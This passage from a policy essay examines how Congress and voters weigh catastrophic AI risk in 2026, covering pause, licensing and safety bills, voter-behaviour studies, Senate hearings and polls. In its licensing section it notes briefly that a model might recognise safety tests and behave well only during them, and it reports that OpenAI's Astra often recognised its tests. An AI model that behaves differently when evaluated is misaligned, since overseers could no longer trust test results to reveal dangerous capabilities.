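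The ban applies equally whether the risk is 10%, the 0.38% that superforecasters estimated in 2022, or practically zero. If the sceptics are right, society loses the benefits without becoming safer. The ban might also prevent some of the research that would show they are right. Repealing it could be politically difficult, because politicians who voted for repeal would take the blame for any later disaster, while few voters would miss a medicine that was never discovered.

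Licensing avoids some of the problems of both approaches. The government need not show that disaster is imminent, and a developer can go ahead if it meets the standard. But somebody still has to decide what counts as safe enough. If developers had to prove that a model could not cause a catastrophe, no frontier model would pass, and the licence would amount to a ban. A standard based on tests could let a dangerous model pass if it recognised the tests and behaved well during them, and OpenAI's Astra often recognised its tests.

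The SAFE AI Act combines an emergency power with standing rules. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeting models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", so the power has much the same weakness as the imminence test in the FRONTIER Act. The standards and limits on growth could deal with slower dangers, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. In Gan's model, the whole period of dangerous development at full speed also lasts 18 months. If that period began on the day the bill became law, the government would have only the emergency power for nearly all of it.

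## How legislators weigh catastrophe against immediate harms

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. A legislator who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously still has to find time for it among problems that voters already notice, such as electricity bills, jobs and children's safety online. Legislators may also get little credit for preventing a disaster, because voters can't see what was prevented.

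### Whether voters reward prevention

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters. They compared the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 counties with federal spending in each county on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

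Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The government was spending about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

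Relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief a year or two earlier, although the title calls voters myopic. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded payments to individuals and ignored relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris. Protection from a pandemic or a dangerous AI system is also a shared benefit, so this evidence suggests that voters would give a politician little credit for providing it.

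In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) object that election results do not reveal what voters want. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 about natural and public health disasters. Asked whether the government should prioritise prevention or relief, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention also had majority support among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, and hearing arguments for relief hardly narrowed its lead. Respondents favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention.

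The two studies are compatible, because the survey told respondents what each governor had spent, whereas real voters may never hear about a stronger levee. Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that legislators typically think voters care more about relief than preparedness.

Short told Georgia Tech that voters are unlikely to punish spending on prevention if it is not wasteful, has bipartisan support and comes with an explanation of the losses it avoids. Screening DNA orders could meet those conditions fairly easily. A halt to frontier AI would be harder to defend to voters, because its costs could be much larger and the parties disagree about it. But voters would certainly notice a halt, so its supporters could at least claim credit for acting.

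Healy and Malhotra also describe how a disaster can change voters' priorities. Experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, and the measure won majorities in places that would gain little from it directly. A limited AI disaster might have a similar effect on Congress. But extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so preventing it cannot depend on this pattern.

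### How politicians judge risk

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. One was a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. In its usual form, some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The others get the same options described in terms of deaths, and choose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody dies.

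*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports how 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens responded when offered a gamble. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 41% of politicians and 36% of citizens took the gamble. When they were described in terms of deaths, 80% of politicians and 71% of citizens took it. The wording therefore affected politicians' choices at least as much as citizens' choices.

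This could affect the debate on a pause. An opponent who describes a pause as a certain loss of American leadership makes continuing look like a gamble worth taking, while a supporter who describes it as keeping everyone alive makes caution more attractive. But the experiment's one-in-three chance is much larger than most estimates of AI risk, and the experiment does not show whether politicians treat a 0.1% chance of disaster differently from a 10% chance.

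In another problem, 84% of politicians agreed to put a further $100 million into a government loan programme that had lost money, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret the difference as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep investing after a loss. However, politicians were no more willing to continue when the loss was $200 million than when it was $50 million, so they may just have liked the programme more than citizens did.

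Politicians also stuck more closely than citizens to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. The status quo is now AI development without a broad federal law, so this habit favours continuing development. If Congress imposed a pause, the same habit could make the pause hard to end. Both groups wanted nearly the same return for waiting two years on an investment, so politicians were not clearly more impatient than citizens.

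Surveys of legislators about AI itself are scarce and small. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses answers from 129 of the 7,355 state legislative offices contacted, a response rate of about 2%. The offices responded in the winter of 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released. They answered questions about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and how to balance ethics against innovation, which are much broader questions than how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe.

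Jacobson and colleagues also studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills often won support from both parties because neither yet had a fixed position on AI, and because sponsors could avoid more divisive subjects by presenting the bills as, for example, insurance or transport policy. Agreement became harder as bills moved from creating study groups to setting firm rules and as lobbyists became better organised.

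Forty members of Ohio's General Assembly answered a more recent, anonymous survey in March 2026, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most used AI in their own work, but they still had not settled how government should regulate it or which level of government should do so.

### What senators heard in 2023

In July 2023, Amodei described biological attacks as a "medium-term" risk and said that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. Reuters reported that Blumenthal wanted to "use this hearing to write laws", and that the Republican Josh Hawley asked for safeguards to ensure that AI was good for Americans. Both senators responded to the seriousness of the threat and to who gave the warning, not to an estimate of its probability. Two years later they introduced a bill for compulsory testing, which has not passed.

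*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 people, who overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they shaped how senators understood AI and made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. Because her analysis covers only what the senators heard, it can't establish what they would have decided after hearing from other witnesses.

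When another Senate subcommittee discussed threats to national security in September 2023, its chair, Maggie Hassan, said that Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks than to other dangers from AI (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). The Republican Mitt Romney said he was "more terrified" than hopeful, though he acknowledged benefits for medicine and business. He mentioned four possible responses, all of which Congress is still debating: an international agreement, a new federal agency, testing before release and control of computer chips.

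The witnesses gave Hassan and Romney reasons to think an attack was becoming easier. Gregory Allen, of the think tank CSIS, said that the American biological weapons programme in the Second World War had employed about 4,000 people, whereas amateurs could now modify the genes of viruses. He added that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group with scientifically trained members, had tried and failed to use biological weapons in the 1990s.

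Jeff Alstott of RAND went further than Amodei, testifying that AI could already help people with attacks that would cause pandemics. His testimony does not by itself show that AI gives attackers more help than they could get without it, because a search engine might help them just as much.

The biologist Alexander Titus raised that problem at a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios in December 2023. In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* (2023), he recalled asking teams that tested AI models how much of the information was already on the internet and how much the models added to the risk. To his knowledge, nobody had yet made the comparison. He wanted Congress to establish a baseline and track changes from it, which is close to asking how much a policy would reduce the risk.

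Titus also described a doomsday scenario he thought the debate had neglected, in which fear leads governments to restrict AI in biology, and people die because new drugs arrive late or go hungry because food production stalls. He warned against both overestimating and underestimating the danger, and supported better screening of DNA orders. In his statement he did not estimate how many people either mistake would kill. The 2025 trial with beginners supplied one of the comparisons he had asked for.

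### The reaction in September 2026

In April 2026, Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol with two researchers in North America and two in China. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four agreed that warnings such as Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction were not overstated. Sanders complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat.

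That changed, at least briefly, after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes most as Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing and announced his bill with Casar. Others promoted bills they had already written. The Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent safety talks with China, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

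Ted Cruz called the warnings "scary stuff" on television and hoped to make progress on the bill he was negotiating with Klobuchar. He and David Sacks, a White House adviser, also shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own, but even if he had coordinated with campaigners, that would not settle whether the risk was real.

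Republican leaders were much less alarmed. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the fears of extinction were overstated and that companies could slow down if they wanted to. He said Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China". Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

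Trump's actions were less dismissive than his posts. He had supported kill switches, and his administration had used export controls against Anthropic's models. Later in September he and the heads of the main AI companies signed the voluntary accord, which relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

Congress also had little time to pass an AI bill before the November elections. The House had four days left in session, and the Senate's Republican leaders doubted that any AI bill would get a vote in time. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch that week had not covered AI regulation in depth. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a bill for a kill switch that companies would control. He would seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’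 AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the elections "would be impossible".

### The reasons legislators give

The table sets the main reasons that politicians gave in public beside the five premises of the argument for a halt.

| Reason | Who gave it | Premise it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own developers warn of extinction | Blumenthal, Sanders | 1: the chance of catastrophe |
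| The warnings are overstated or a hoax | Johnson, Trump | 1: the chance of catastrophe |
| "We need AI to flourish" | Nathaniel Moran | 3: the benefits of continuing |
| China would take the lead | Johnson, Guthrie | 4: whether a pause would help |
| Companies can regulate themselves | Johnson | 5: less drastic measures |
| Companies cannot police themselves | Schiff, Elizabeth Warren | 5: less drastic measures |
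| The public has had almost no say | Sanders | None, since it concerns consent |

None of these arguments compares the chance of catastrophe with a policy to the chance without it. Becker's aeroplane comparison in California gave a number for the level of risk, but not for how much a policy would change it. Politicians also say little about Premise 2. They call the danger unacceptable or exaggerated without saying what chance of disaster they would accept.

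Legislators cannot calculate the risk themselves, so it is reasonable for them to consider who is giving a warning and what that person has to gain. Their fear of losing to China is also relevant to whether a pause would work.

Legislators can even lose trust in someone who cites a frightening number. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility, and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong". The same Democrat supported a special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" for their own staff to learn the subject in depth.

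Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought regulating AI should be easier than reducing the national debt, because "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". But Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and other companies welcome sensible rules in public but have at times privately warned against rules they consider too burdensome, and that the companies often disagree with one another.

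### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics think legislators should hear less about extinction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI already harms people through biased decisions, fraud and sexual deepfakes, and legislators have limited time. If they spend it on a speculative disaster, they may neglect harms they could reduce now. AI companies could also benefit, because a debate about future superintelligence draws attention away from their current products.

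A committee of Britain's House of Lords took a similar view. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee still accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

Critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and so distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people worry about extinction. The paper also questions whether more investment would necessarily reduce attention to present harms.

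Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious various outcomes would be.

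Reading about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not lower their ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. Participants considered bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than an existential catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

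The second experiment gave one sign of distraction. Participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11, which chance could easily explain. Together, the experiments are good evidence that reading a few headlines does not make people stop caring about immediate harms.

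The experiments are weaker evidence about legislatures, because a person can worry about extinction and deepfakes at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

The record in Congress gives only limited support to the claim that fear of catastrophe distracts legislators from immediate harms. The Senate subcommittee that heard Amodei in July 2023 later held hearings on journalism and election deepfakes. In September 2026, when fear of extinction was at its height, Johnson planned a House vote on a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of a broader AI bill. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that state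 lawmakers took up children's mental health, automated decisions and worst-case catastrophes in the same sessions.

These examples do not rule out the possibility that extinction warnings crowd out attention to present harms, because nobody knows what the committees would have done without the warnings. Researchers could investigate this by comparing hearings, staff time and enforcement budgets before and after a surge of warnings. They would have to account for improvements in AI models, which can make both present harms and catastrophe seem more urgent.

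### Children, electricity and state laws

Campaigners have reasons to connect catastrophic risks with immediate harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from existing research and a message test with 1,063 people that talking about jobs, relationships and mental health raises more public concern than talking about extinction. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise on policy, so they have an interest in finding an effective message. People who are concerned may also not support a halt. Somebody worried about a child's use of chatbots, for example, may want age limits but not object to more capable models.

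At Sanders's April discussion, the physicist Max Tegmark, who put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI above 20%, also spoke about Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Both examples support his complaint that the industry is poorly regulated, but the two problems need different rules, because a limit on training more powerful models would not make an existing chatbot safer for teenagers.

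In its legislative framework of March 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to protect children, prevent a surge in electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI. The aims listed in the report do not include preventing a catastrophe.

Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, writes that the administration also wants a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to override state AI regulations. Two earlier attempts to pass an override in Congress failed. The administration defends the framework partly as protection from "woke" state laws, and cites New York's RAISE Act, which deals with catastrophic risk, as an example. Congress could therefore give parents new protections while removing some of the few existing rules on catastrophe.

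Supporters of catastrophe legislation have also offered to override state rules as part of a deal. One national rule is simpler for a company than many state rules. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules for three years, and it lost support among some safety advocates and Democrats as a result. Whether such a deal reduces the risk depends on how strong the national rule is. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes an override if the federal standard is too weak.

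Common Dreams reports a September Associated Press poll in which about 60% of voters supported limits on new data centres, with broad agreement across the parties about their effects on water and electricity prices. Sanders's proposed moratorium on construction could draw on that support to slow AI as well. But a legislator who votes to limit data centres because of electricity prices might be satisfied if companies paid for their own power, and companies could then keep developing more capable models.

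### What the polls on a pause measured

The most direct recent poll comes from Politico, also in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that 48% of Americans favoured "pausing development of more advanced AI models" and 31% favoured continued development, leaving 21% who chose neither. The reported wording omits how long the pause would last, what people would give up and whether China would stop too, so support could change once a bill supplied those details.

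In the same poll, 63% said that AI could destroy humanity one day. This figure includes everyone who rated the risk between "moderate" and "certain". Someone who takes "moderate" to mean 1% would count the same as someone who takes it to mean 50%, so the result cannot be compared with the experts' estimates.

Other questions produce larger majorities but are less informative about support for a pause. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% thought AI had been developing "too fast", but safety rules might address that concern without a halt. At his April event Sanders cited a poll in which 95% opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. Few people would favour a race described as uncontrolled, and someone who opposes a pause could agree with that majority and support tests or licences instead.

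### After the November elections

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This suggests the subject mattered, but it is weak evidence of a mandate for a pause because the combined category does not separate fear of extinction from anger about electricity bills.

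Democrats now have to decide who will handle AI. Gallego and Lieu had proposed select committees, which are temporary and focus on a single subject. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled one out in October, but in November some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own committees' authority. A select committee could build expertise and give catastrophe a regular place on the agenda, but it could also produce reports and no law, as earlier AI working groups did.

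A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly after an AI incident. The caucus is an informal group and cannot approve legislation, but its quick advice may be useful if the best chance to pass a law comes soon after something goes wrong, as it did with Hurricane Katrina.

The new Democratic majority has promised to investigate Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and the administration's decisions on chip exports to China. It also plans to examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. These inquiries will compete with safety rules for hearing time, but they can also help the case for those rules. After questioning Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren said his conduct showed why Congress had to pass laws instead of trusting the industry.

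Outside groups are pressing for more. WPXI reports that a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in December, with a budget of at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development. The group modeled the campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. But Congress would have to pass the pause first, and that could be harder than passing the safety rules.

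Even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need at least four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most legislation requires in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. States may move faster, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats look for common ground with the White House framework, but warns that they may find it hard to do so while convincing voters that a bill addresses all their concerns. A bill that protected children and limited electricity costs could also require safety tests. The administration would probably want the bill to override state laws in return, and Democrats would have to judge whether the federal tests were worth more than the state rules they replaced.
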